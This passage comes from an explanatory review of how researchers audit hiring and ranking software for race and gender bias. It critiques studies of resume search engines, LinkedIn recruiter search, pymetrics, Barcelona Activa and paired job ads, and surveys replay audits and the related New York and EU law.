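In a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters, 47 percent of the people whom BISG labeled Black were white, and 14 percent of those it labeled white were Black. By the same arithmetic as before, a gap measured with such labels would be only about 35 percent of its true size. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, the corrected test detected cases in which an ad reached Black users at 74 to 92 percent of the normal rate, but an auditor who ignored the labeling errors missed them.

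Imana and colleagues tested the method only on simulated ads. The method assumes that the platform's bias follows people's true race and is unrelated to the labeling errors. It also treats the error rates as exact, and the final test treats the corrected counts as observed. When the correction enlarges a gap, it also enlarges the gap's chance error, so the test will probably raise too many false alarms.

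An auditor of a ranking can see individual names, which allows more detailed corrections. Ghazimatin and colleagues show that a simple rescaling works if, within each true group, labeling errors are unrelated to rank. As with ignorability, the auditor can't confirm this assumption from the ranking and the guessed labels. The auditor also needs error rates for similar candidates, and rates measured on voters in North Carolina may not apply to software engineers in New York.

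### When the software guesses too

Ranking software may itself rely on guessed labels. LinkedIn's 2019 system counted candidates by inferred gender when it set its targets. If an auditor guesses gender the same way, the list can look balanced even when women are under-represented.

Ghosh and colleagues studied this problem with another of LinkedIn's published re-ordering methods. They ran it in simulations and on three real datasets, using the error rates of five programs that guess race or gender. The programs tended to mislabel minorities as white. With these labels, the re-ordered lists were often much closer to the original unfair ranking than to the best achievable one, and some groups that had been fairly placed were put at a disadvantage. The researchers advise against using guessed labels for re-ordering unless they are extremely accurate. *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*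 builds the known chance of error into the ranking method, but assumes that errors occur randomly and independently for each person.

If the software reacts to names, the right label depends on the question. Suppose it marks down applicants with typically female names, including a man called Ashley. An auditor measuring the direct effect of the name should count Ashley with the women, because the software marks him down too, but one measuring the total harm to women should count him with the men. In the second case, the gap between actual women and men is smaller than the gap between female and male names, so dividing the name gap by 1 − 2e would enlarge an estimate that is already too large.

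In a correspondence audit, the researcher assigns each application a signal of race or gender, so comparing callback rates doesn't require guessing anyone's group. Employers may still misread some names, which shrinks the gap between those rates.

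## What have observational audits of hiring systems found?

Researchers have used records of real candidates to audit resume search engines, LinkedIn's recruiter search, a company that screens applicants with computer games, and a public employment agency. They found gaps between groups in every case. But the audits measured different kinds of gaps, and none of them is enough to show that software treated anyone differently because of sex or race.

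### Resume search on three job sites

Recruiters can search the resumes on a job site by keyword. In *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (2018), Chen, Ma and colleagues audited this search on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder. They searched for 35 job titles in 20 American cities and collected data on about 855,000 candidates. The sites may work quite differently now, but the study is still useful because it combined an observational comparison with controlled experiments.

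The researchers recorded features such as education, experience, how recently the candidate had updated the resume, and how well the candidate's job title matched the search. They used each candidate's first name to estimate the probability that the candidate was a man. They then used regressions to predict the base-2 logarithm of a candidate's rank from these features and this probability.

Rank 1 is the top of the list, so a negative coefficient for being a man means men ranked higher. Among the first 100 results on Indeed, the coefficient was −0.042. Since 2^−0.042 is about 0.97, a man's rank number was about 3 percent lower than that of a woman with the same recorded features. If she ranked 50th, he would rank about 1.4 places above her. The coefficient for having the newest resume instead of the oldest was −2.053, which is equivalent to moving from 50th to 12th.

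A regression can produce a false gap if it has the wrong form, so the researchers repeated the analysis on matched men and women. Exact matching kept fewer than 1 percent of candidates because few people had identical features. The researchers then used coarsened exact matching, which groups similar values together so that, for example, someone with six years' experience could match someone with seven. This kept between 35 and 52 percent of the men and women in the first 1,000 results on each site.

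The table converts the 12 coefficients in the supplement to *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* into percentages. Each figure shows how much lower a man's rank number was than a similar woman's.

| Site | First 1,000, all candidates | First 1,000, matched | First 100, all candidates | First 100, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed | 1.3% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
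| Monster | 2.9% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| CareerBuilder | 2.7% | 1.4% | 4.8% | 3.7% |

All 12 models show an advantage for men, and the result is statistically significant in all but the matched comparison for CareerBuilder's first 1,000 candidates. The researchers present this consistency as strong support for their findings, but the models share much of their data, because the matched candidates are a subset of all candidates and the first 100 are part of the first 1,000. The agreement between three separate sites is better evidence than the count of 11 out of 12.

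The result also depends on using the logarithm of rank. Among the matched candidates in Indeed's first 1,000, men had an average rank of 484 and women 481, so the plain average slightly favors women. Logarithms give more weight to differences near the top. Suppose two men are ranked 10th and 90th and two women are ranked 45th and 50th. The women have the better average rank, but the men have the better average logarithm because one of them is near the top. Logarithms are a reasonable choice because recruiters start at the top, but the finding that men ranked higher then applies mainly to the early results.

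### Why an experiment found no use of gender

Chen and colleagues also ran controlled experiments on the sites and concluded that the ranking software did not use a candidate's inferred gender as an explicit feature. The experiments tested for a direct effect, whereas the adjusted gap in the regressions can also reflect hidden features, so the two results are consistent.

An omitted feature could have less influence than a matching job title and still account for the full gap of −0.042 in Indeed's first 100. In the model that estimated this gap, a matching job title had a coefficient of −0.518. If the omitted feature had a coefficient of −0.42, and men had it 10 percentage points more often than women with the same recorded features, the omitted-feature formula would give a gap of −0.42 × 0.10 = −0.042.

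Such features could easily exist, because the researchers measured resumes more crudely than a search engine might. They scored a job title by the share of search words it contained, so "software designer" scored one half in a search for "software engineer". A search engine that recognized related job titles, or used the rest of the resume, could rank two people differently who looked identical in the researchers' data. The matched models reproduced the sites' rankings closely in most searches, but a gap of 3 percent is small enough to come from the part they did not reproduce.

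Chen's dissertation, *Measuring algorithms in online marketplaces* (2017), described the inequality on the three sites as almost always to the detriment of women. The data support the narrower conclusion that men tended to rank slightly above women with similar recorded features. Given the experiments, the software probably produced this gap by using other information in the resumes, not by inferring gender. It is unknown whether that information was relevant to the jobs.

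### LinkedIn's recruiter search

Behzad and colleagues had less information about how LinkedIn ranks candidates, and they measured a raw gap instead of an adjusted one. In 40 of their 78 searches, they entered an occupation such as "civil engineer" and recorded up to 200 results. For the other 38, they took real job postings, used an OpenAI model to turn the requirements into search terms, and narrowed each search until they could collect all the results.

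Even these lists were incomplete, because Recruiter Lite hides the details of anyone more than three connections away from the account holder, and the auditors skipped those people. Among the first 200 results, they skipped nobody in the search for software developers but 125 people in the search for carpenters. One search based on a job posting returned 993 people, of whom 541 were hidden. If LinkedIn balances the full list by gender, the visible part can still be unbalanced, because the hidden people may include more women or be concentrated near the top.

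The best evidence comes from 12 searches in which less than 1 percent of the list was missing. Women were sharply under-represented near the top of many of these lists, and the researchers report that women were consistently the worse-represented gender. But 11 of the 12 searches were for jobs in software, data, AI or app design, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of work. In the searches by occupation, women were under-represented early in the results for software developers and construction managers, and men were under-represented early in the results for human resources managers and interior designers.

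The researchers also compared their results with LinkedIn's own figures. LinkedIn had reported an average MinSkew@100 of −0.011 after re-ordering, which is close to parity, but the audit's averages were much lower.

| Results counted | Average MinSkew | Worse-represented gender's share, compared with parity |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 | −0.360 | 70% |
| First 50 | −0.278 | 76% |
| First 75 | −0.247 | 78% |
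| First 100 | −0.213 | 81% |

All four averages differ significantly from −0.011. They also qualify the finding that the gap had mostly disappeared by the hundredth result, because that finding uses the difference between two shares, while MinSkew uses their ratio. If women are 20 percent of the pool and 16 percent of the first 100 results, the difference is only 4 points, but their share of the results is 80 percent of their share of the pool.

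This test has two weaknesses. It covered 72 searches, so at least 34 must have been by occupation, and for those the auditors didn't know the gender mix of the full pool. Its benchmark was also so strict that even a random order would miss it. In a large pool that is half women, a random order would average about −0.19 for the first 25 results and −0.09 for the first 100. If the pool were 20 percent women, the averages would be about −0.26 and −0.11. The audit's figures are worse than these, but by much less than the comparison with −0.011 suggests.

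A random order would also disadvantage men about as often as women, but this did not happen in the 12 most complete searches. So there is good evidence that women were under-represented near the top of these search results, and that the results were less balanced than LinkedIn had reported. The 2019 rule allows a shortfall of less than one place, so LinkedIn either no longer applied the rule, or applied it to a different list or with different gender labels.

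Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still adjusts its rankings by gender, because the disparities shrink further down the list. This conclusion is less convincing, because some of that shrinkage is arithmetic and would occur without any adjustment, especially in short lists. Six of the eight searches they selected for completeness returned fewer than 200 people.

### Turnover near the top

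The auditors repeated many searches over five days and measured churn, the share of a group's members in the top results on one day who were missing from them on a later day. Women's churn was about 7 percentage points higher than men's in both the top 25 and the top 50 results, and the difference was statistically significant. Candidates who drop out of the top results are less likely to be seen by recruiters who search later.

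Women's lower ranks may also explain part of the difference. If the women in the first 25 tend to be closer to 25th place than the men, a small reshuffle will push more of them out, even if everyone is equally likely to move up or down. Comparing men and women who started at the same rank would help separate this effect from a difference in how the software refreshes the list.

### What limits a causal reading of the LinkedIn results

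The auditors could not see LinkedIn's estimates of how qualified candidates were or how likely they were to reply to a recruiter. If LinkedIn predicted different reply rates for men and women, that difference could have created the raw gap or hidden part of a direct penalty. The auditors also didn't know which candidates were open to work. Being open to work could affect both candidates' ranking and how long they stay in the results.

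The auditors roughly estimate that the account they used could reach 4.5 million people, and a recruiter using another account could run the same search and see a different pool with a different mix of men and women. The gap therefore describes these searches from this account fairly reliably, but it can't show whether changing a candidate's gender would change their rank.

### Game-based screening at 156 employers

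The vendor pymetrics gave researchers a record of its software's decision on every application, a kind of data that Behzad and colleagues did not have. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues analyzed about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 short games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1, and those who score above 0.5 are "recommended".

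The researchers looked for adverse impact, which US agencies use as a statistical sign of a disparate effect when deciding what to investigate. Under the agencies' four-fifths rule, a group faces adverse impact if its selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The researchers also required the difference to be statistically significant.

Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The Black rate is 90 percent of the white rate, so the software passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported the same conclusion from combined data. But many positions failed when Bommasani and colleagues tested each one separately.

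| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

If Black and Asian applicants had been recommended for these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have passed. Gender gaps were much rarer, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

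Combining the positions hides these results because small gaps in most positions dilute a large gap in a few. In this invented example, ten positions each have 100 white and 100 Black applicants.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine positions | 522 of 900 | 495 of 900 | 0.95 |
| One position | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
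| All ten | 582 of 1,000 | 525 of 1,000 | 0.90 |

The combined figures nearly match the real ones for pymetrics, but Black applicants for one position are recommended at half the rate of white applicants. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel when positions are combined, as they would if a vendor recommended only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses. In the real data, grouping positions by occupation still hid the adverse impact in every group except architecture and engineering.

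Testing hundreds of positions will produce some failures by chance, so the researchers controlled the false discovery rate at 5 percent. This removed 54 of the 136 positions that had initially failed for Black applicants. The test may still flag slightly too many positions, because it compares each group with whichever group happened to do best. But that would also affect Hispanic applicants, who were nearly as numerous as Black applicants among those who reported their race, and almost no positions failed for them. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the 82 failures that remained for Black applicants.

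A bigger concern is that about 60 percent of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers excluded any position where too few did. They expect their totals to be too low as a result. This is likely for the number of people affected, but the share of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race play the games differently from those who don't.

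### Why game-based inputs resist matching

The pymetrics models use only data on how people play games, so a name or race label has no direct effect on the scores. The adverse impact must come from differences in how the groups played, combined with how the models scored that play.

Even if an auditor could get two players to produce identical gameplay, their scores would be equal, so a matched test can't explain the gap. To explain it, researchers would need to learn which features of play lower Black applicants' scores and whether those features predict job performance.

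Bommasani and colleagues did use controlled inputs, but to test the same applicants for different jobs. They had pymetrics run existing gameplay data from 1,000 applicants through 495 models, and got usable results for 939 applicants. Every applicant would have been recommended by at least 52 of the models, so none would have been rejected for every job. The experiment provides no evidence about race because it did not vary race.

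The researchers also found that about 4 percent of the 522 people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues on 108 large companies, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that relying on a single vendor may explain the difference.

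The two kinds of data are hard to compare, however. Kline and colleagues wrote their applications to be about equally attractive, so employers had few lasting differences between applicants to agree on. Real applicants differ more, so even separate vendors might reject many of the same people. The pymetrics data show that rejections were correlated, but not how much of the correlation came from sharing a vendor.

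The researchers' main claim about adverse impact is well supported. Some pymetrics models recommended Black and Asian applicants at much lower rates than other groups, and the combined figures didn't show this. These differences could justify an investigation, but they don't establish unlawful discrimination. The researchers had no data on job performance, couldn't tell whether a less harmful model would have worked as well, and didn't see the employers' final decisions.

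### A public employment agency in Barcelona

At pymetrics, a model makes each recommendation by itself, but many agencies combine software with human judgment, which makes the source of a gap harder to trace. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service, using about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. An analyst there turns an employer's requirements into search terms, enters them in TalentClue, a commercial platform, reviews the profiles it returns and sends the employer a shortlist.

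Women were 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell argues that an auditor who made only this comparison would have judged the system fair. The gaps appear when shortlisting rates are split by type of vacancy.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
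| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Women's profiles were also matched to vacancies that paid less. The average minimum salary was €16,492 for women and €17,639 for men, and it was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors.

These comparisons don't show that men and women were treated differently for the same vacancy. Suppose office jobs have five shortlist places for every 100 matched candidates, while warehouse jobs have five for every 50. If analysts match women mainly to office jobs, women will have a lower shortlisting rate overall, even if every shortlist has the same gender mix as its pool. Splitting the data by salary removes this problem only if jobs in the same salary band are similarly competitive. Testing each vacancy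 separately, as Bommasani and colleagues did with positions, would address it more directly, though many vacancies may have had too few candidates for this.

A stronger comparison follows women's share from one stage to the next within each sector. In real estate and architecture, women were 27 percent of matched candidates but 14.6 percent of those shortlisted. Their share also fell significantly in industry, energy and logistics, rose in healthcare, and did not change significantly in the other 15 sectors. The platform had already returned the matched candidates, so women's share fell when analysts chose among them. The platform may still have contributed by listing men first.

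The data don't include candidates' skills or work experience, so the auditor could not compare equally qualified men and women. Galdón-Clavell says that differences in candidates' preferences can't explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts do the matching. But analysts may consider the hours a candidate wants, and men and women may differ in experience. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges as a limitation that the data can't separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts, and that the gaps are not causal effects of any one of them.

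Direct discrimination is also possible. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency keeps no record of which filters they use. Without that record, an auditor cannot tell whether analysts excluded women from particular searches, because a real difference in experience could produce the same figures.

The audit's significance tests appear to treat each pairing as independent, although the same person can appear in many, which would make their results look more certain than they are. The audit also reports that the agency forwarded 0.077 percent of the 242 candidates from outside the EU to employers. That is less than one person, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

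The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18 percent to 9, but this can't account for all of the narrowing, because the gap shrank by four-fifths and the overall rate only by half. Changes in the candidates, the vacancies or the analysts' decisions could have contributed.

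### What the audits share and where they differ

| | Resume search engines | LinkedIn | pymetrics | Barcelona Activa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Rank | Share of top results | Software's recommendation | Place on a shortlist |
| People compared | Candidates with similar recorded features | Everyone visible in a search | Applicants to the same position | Candidates for similar types of vacancy |
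| Important missing information | Full content of the resumes | Predicted replies and job-seeking status | Job performance | Skills, experience and search filters |
| Direct use of sex or race | None found in experiments | Unknown | None, since models use only gameplay | Possible through a sex filter |

The gaps can't be compared by size, because the 3 percent difference in rank on Indeed remains after adjusting for a dozen or so features, while the LinkedIn and pymetrics figures are not adjusted this way. A small change in rank may also matter a great deal at the bottom of the first page and not at all further down.

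A broad average would have been misleading in all four cases. Men and women had similar average ranks on Indeed, the LinkedIn gap was widest in the first 25 results, and the overall figures for pymetrics and Barcelona Activa looked close to equal. But auditors who split their data in many ways will find some gaps by chance. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this across positions, while Galdón-Clavell used the ordinary 5 percent threshold for each test. The main gaps in Barcelona have p-values below 0.001, so they would probably survive a correction, but the same people appear repeatedly in the data, which might weaken the evidence.

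The outside auditors of the job sites and LinkedIn could choose what to search for, but they didn't know what the software had used to score people. The auditors of pymetrics and Barcelona Activa had records from inside the process, including people who were turned down, but had to work with the existing vacancies and candidates. The pymetrics records are detailed enough to attribute the gap in recommendations to the software, but the Barcelona records don't show how much of the gap came from the software, the analysts and the candidates' own histories.

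## Which designs and forms of access recover some of the control?

An auditor who can't put matched candidates into a ranking system can still recover part of the control that matching provides. Fuller data about real searches recovers the least. Rerunning the company's own software on real candidates after changing the group signal recovers the most, but requires the company's cooperation or a legal order.

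### Fuller data about real searches

Behzad and colleagues ended their LinkedIn audit by asking the company, among other things, to let auditors search through a programming interface that doesn't depend on a personal account. Auditors would no longer have to assume that the people missing from the search results resemble the people in them.

Another request is for demographic data, either privacy-protected labels or group totals for each state or metropolitan area. This would improve the baselines, but only about 6 percent of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race. For the rest, the company estimates probabilities, adds them up in encrypted form and discards the individual results, so an auditor who used these totals would still depend on estimates.

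The auditors also want documentation of the ranking steps. They saw unexplained jumps in women's representation at the page breaks, after 25, 50 and 75 results. Documentation might explain these jumps. It would also show which hidden features exist, so auditors could more easily judge how much bias those features could cause.

Even with all this, an auditor comparing Systems A and B would have to trust the company's documentation to learn that only B uses gender.

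### Pairing job ads instead of candidates

An auditor who can't match candidates may be able to match something else, such as the ads they see, as Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) did in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. An advertiser chooses an ad and a target audience, and the platform's software decides who in that audience sees it. The researchers ran pairs of job ads at the same time and to the same audience. The jobs in each pair had similar requirements, but one was at a company or in an industry that employed far more women.

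Let s₁ and s₂ be women's shares of the people who saw the first and second ads, and let o be women's share of the qualified people who were online. The auditor can't see o, but it is the same for both ads. If the platform considers only qualifications, s₁ and s₂ should be equal apart from chance, whatever o is. Men and women may differ in their qualifications or in how many other advertisers want to reach them, but these differences affect both ads equally and so cancel out.

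LinkedIn reported viewers' counties but not their gender. The researchers therefore built audiences from North Carolina voter records, using only men from half of the counties and only women from the other half, so that a viewer's county revealed their gender. They ran each pair of ads with three different audiences.

| Job and employers | Women's share of each workforce | Facebook runs with significant skew | LinkedIn runs with significant skew |
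|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver, Domino's and Instacart | 2% and over 50% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer, Nvidia and Netflix | 19% and 35% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate, car dealer and jeweler | 18% and 62% | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The Nvidia figure covers all employees, the Netflix figure covers technical staff, and the sales figures are for whole industries. On Facebook, the skew matched the existing workforces, so relatively more women saw the ads for Instacart and Netflix. In these runs, the researchers asked the platform to find people likely to respond. When they asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps shrank, but at least two of the three runs for each job still showed a significant skew.

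The single significant result on LinkedIn is weak evidence of bias, because nine tests at the 5 percent level have about a 37 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The paper also contradicts itself about the direction of this result. The researchers had predicted that more women would see the jeweler's ad, but the paper describes that outcome as the opposite of what they expected.

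But the LinkedIn results don't rule out a skew either. In one run of ads for delivery drivers, women were 49.2 percent of the Domino's ad's identifiable viewers and 54.5 percent of the Instacart ad's. The 95 percent interval for that 5.3-point gap is about −1 to 12 points. LinkedIn hides small county totals for privacy, so the researchers couldn't identify the gender behind more than 40 percent of the views in this run.

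Comparing who sees ads for two similar jobs removes the need to assume that men and women in the audience are alike. The comparison still relies on the two jobs having the same requirements, and it can't detect a bias that affects both ads equally. If women were half of the qualified people online but only 40 percent of the viewers of each ad, the measured gap would be zero. The platform may also be responding to people's past clicks rather than their gender. Under the study's definition, that is discrimination if it doesn't reflect qualifications, but it isn't a direct effect of gender.

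The same team later corrected for guessed race labels, and Behzad and colleagues cite the team's evidence of bias in how Meta delivers education ads. An auditor of recruiter search could make a similar comparison by searching for the same skills under two job titles. But the two searches might retrieve different people, so differences between candidates would not cancel out as they do in a shared audience.

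### Changes to the software

When a company changes its software for reasons unrelated to the candidates in a particular search, an auditor who can compare rankings with and without the change has a natural experiment. The best case is a product test in which the company randomly assigns searches to two versions of a scoring program. For example, one version might use a gender field and the other ignore it, with everything else the same.

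| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that use the gender field | 30 percent | 20 percent | −10 points |
| Searches that ignore it | 27 percent | 23 percent | −4 points |

Suppose a company randomly assigns candidates to two versions of its ranking program, one with the gender field and one without. The gap between men and women is 10 points with the field and 4 points without it. Random assignment makes the two groups of candidates similar on average, including in features the auditor can't see. If those hidden features contribute equally to both gaps, subtracting one gap from the other removes their contribution. The auditor can then attribute 6 points to the gender field and 4 to other inputs without seeing those inputs. But if the company retrains the program without the field, other inputs may start to stand in for gender, and the comparison would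 then measure the effect of the whole redesign.

If the company switches every search to the new version on the same day, the auditor must assume that the gap would have stayed the same without the switch. A seasonal change in who is looking for work could break this assumption. If the company instead leaves some searches unchanged, the auditor can help correct for such changes by subtracting any change in the gap for those searches over the same period.

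Suppose two candidates have equal scores, and a random tie-break puts one 25th, at the bottom of the first page, and the other 26th, at the top of the second. Comparing many such pairs shows how much being on the first page helps a candidate. It can also show whether recruiters respond differently to men and women at the same rank. It can't show whether the scores were biased, because the software had already scored the candidates equally.

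Geyik and colleagues reported a randomized product test of this kind, a three-week trial of LinkedIn's re-ordering step. The trial is good evidence that re-ordering made the top results more balanced. It didn't test whether the scores penalized women, because both groups of recruiters got rankings based on the same scoring method.

Outsiders can sometimes use a product's own settings to compare rankings. Behzad and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers compared Twitter's algorithmic timeline with its chronological one, using more than 800,000 tweets shown to 243 users. If a recruiting tool let users sort the same candidates by date, an auditor could compare that order with the default ranking. The comparison would show how much the default ranking changes the gap, but not which inputs cause the change.

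### Test profiles that recruiters never see

The LinkedIn auditors' most ambitious request is for sandbox accounts, synthetic profiles that real recruiters never see but an auditor can retrieve with a special key. An auditor could present the same profile as a man's in one search and a woman's in another. This would estimate the direct effect of gender without assuming ignorability or overlap.

The result would apply to the kinds of profiles the auditor writes. Because these profiles would be new accounts, they would mostly show how the system treats newcomers. LinkedIn could let auditors add a history of replies and site use, but the auditors would need to know which values are realistic.

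Sandbox accounts are also easy for a company to recognize. The company could treat them more fairly than real members, or run them on an older version of the software by mistake. An auditor could partly check for this by copying the profiles of consenting members into the sandbox and comparing the copies' ranks with the members' real ranks. Large differences would suggest that the sandbox is a poor guide to the live system, although the copies' missing history could also cause them.

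### Replaying real candidates

A company can avoid inventing people by scoring real candidates again with a different group signal. In August 2026, Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, set out a procedure for this:

1. Take a candidate's recorded inputs, x, and the software's score for them, s(x).
2. Make a copy, x′, and set every listed protected trait and proxy to its value for the advantaged group. Leave all other inputs unchanged.
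3. Score the copy with the same software and calculate the shift, Δ = s(x) − s(x′). A negative shift means that the candidate's own traits lowered the score.
4. Flag the decision if one score is above the cutoff for advancing and the other is below it.

Replaying logged applications is a correspondence test run from inside the company. The auditor takes a real application from the log and adds a matching one. As in the matched test of Systems A, B and C, the auditor doesn't need to know what the hidden features are. The auditor also doesn't need to find similar men and women to compare, but the log must contain all the inputs, or the replay won't reproduce the original score.

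Barach changes sex, race and age together, so the shift is their combined effect. To isolate one trait's effect, an auditor would change only the inputs that signal it. Checking each decision takes two scores, so auditing 10,000 decisions takes 20,000.

Barach had no access to a commercial hiring system and tested the method on models trained for the study. One used US census records to predict who had a high income, and the study treated a prediction of high income as advancing in a hiring process. The replay changed 8.0 percent of the model's decisions. Only 0.9 percent of decisions changed from rejection to acceptance, so the other changes must have been from acceptance to rejection. Such changes should almost never happen if the copies have the most favorable value of every trait. The study may have used a different baseline for at least one trait, perhaps age. These figures are therefore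 an unreliable measure of how many people the model harmed, though the problem doesn't undermine the basic procedure.

The procedure also misses any proxy that the auditor doesn't change. After Barach corrected every flagged decision, women's selection rate rose from 8 to 45 percent of men's, still well below the four-fifths threshold. Barach attributes the remaining gap to inputs classed as merit, such as education and working hours, which differ between men and women. The same problem would arise if an auditor replaced Joan with John but left "women's chess club" on the resume.

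The auditor could also replace the club, but changing someone's education would test more than the group signal. Replay shows exactly how the software responds to a given set of changes, but the auditor still has to decide which inputs to change.

To measure the effect on rank instead of score, the auditor has to rerun the whole search for each altered candidate while keeping everyone else the same. The rerun has to include retrieval, even for people the software originally left out. Otherwise the test covers only scoring and re-ordering.

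The pymetrics study showed that replay can work with a vendor's real models, although it changed the job rather than the applicant's group.

### Privacy, cost and gaming

Companies object that giving auditors this much access could expose members' data or trade secrets. Informal privacy rules can hinder auditors without protecting people well. LinkedIn withheld size estimates from advertisers for audiences below 300, but Imana and colleagues got around the limit by combining audiences and subtracting. For example, if an audience of engineers and welders has 1,000 members and the engineers alone number 850, the other 150 must be welders.

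They recommend differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise so that a published result reveals very little about any one person. Their 2023 paper, *Having Your Privacy Cake and Eating It Too*, builds this into a proposal for platform-supported auditing. The platform would let an auditor query its estimates of how relevant content is to each user, but would release only noisy results. For the fairness measure they studied, the noise typically meant that an audit needed about four times as much data to reach the same accuracy. A platform with millions of users can readily supply that much data, but the requirement could make audits of small groups or narrow searches impractical.

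Time and money are a more immediate problem for outsiders. The job-ad audit took months of preparation and nearly $5,000 in advertising. Platforms could offer auditors a discount or special access, but Imana and colleagues warn that advertisers might pose as auditors to get these benefits. Vetting auditors would reduce this risk, but it would also give whoever does the vetting some power over which audits go ahead.

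A company that cooperates with an audit may also influence its scope. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* mentions an earlier study, funded by pymetrics, that examined seven of the company's models and found that they had been constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. The newer study found adverse impact, but both findings can be correct because a model can meet a limit on its training data and fail to meet it with real applicants. The researchers in the newer study had records from actual use, and their agreement barred pymetrics from editing, restricting or vetoing the research, although they had to keep some company information confidential.

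### What New York and the European Union require

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get an independent bias audit each year for the automated hiring tools it covers. The audit must report impact ratios by sex and race, the same ratios the four-fifths rule uses. These ratios measure raw gaps between groups, and the law doesn't require a matched test or a replay.

For tools that produce scores, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This is a poor test of a ranking because it ignores the order within the top half. If a search returns 500 men and 500 women, and half of each group score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity, even if the first 25 results are all men.

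Enforcement has also been weak. The maximum penalty is $1,500 a day per violation, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

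The EU AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, which makes it subject to duties on record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. Providers will have to design systems that log events automatically, and regulators, but not independent researchers, will be able to demand documentation and data. The logs could make replay possible, but the Act doesn't require them to contain every input behind a score. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties for recruitment software from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

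Researchers may get more access through the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request unpublished data from very large online platforms, including LinkedIn, to study risks such as discrimination in the EU. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. A request could cover ranking data or the results of product tests, though the platform can object on security or trade-secret grounds. It is less clear whether the law covers LinkedIn's paid recruiting tools. It doesn't cover hiring vendors such as Workday, which are not designated platforms.

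### What a lawsuit can compel

In the United States, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that it would not give an outside auditor. The main test is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which job applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its customers make the decisions.

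The court rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed disparate-impact claims to proceed, as the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. The most useful evidence is therefore each tool's selection rate for different groups. A replay could still help explain a gap in those rates. For example, the plaintiffs argue that Morehouse College, a historically Black college listed on Mobley's resume, could have signaled his race. Replacing Morehouse with a comparable college and scoring the resume again would show whether that entry affected his score.

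In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for people aged 40 or over to bring age claims together, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported. More than 15,000 people have joined. In November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up this group and to reject the wider classes the plaintiffs had proposed. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's arguments, and the court has not yet ruled on them.

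Workday says that the data it handed over doesn't include applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age. If so, even compelled disclosure has not provided the ages an age audit needs. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024, but even a dataset that large can't be used to measure an age gap without the applicants' ages. Estimating ages from graduation dates might help, but some of the estimates would be wrong.

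The company also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. Complete logs would show whether the features scored each application.

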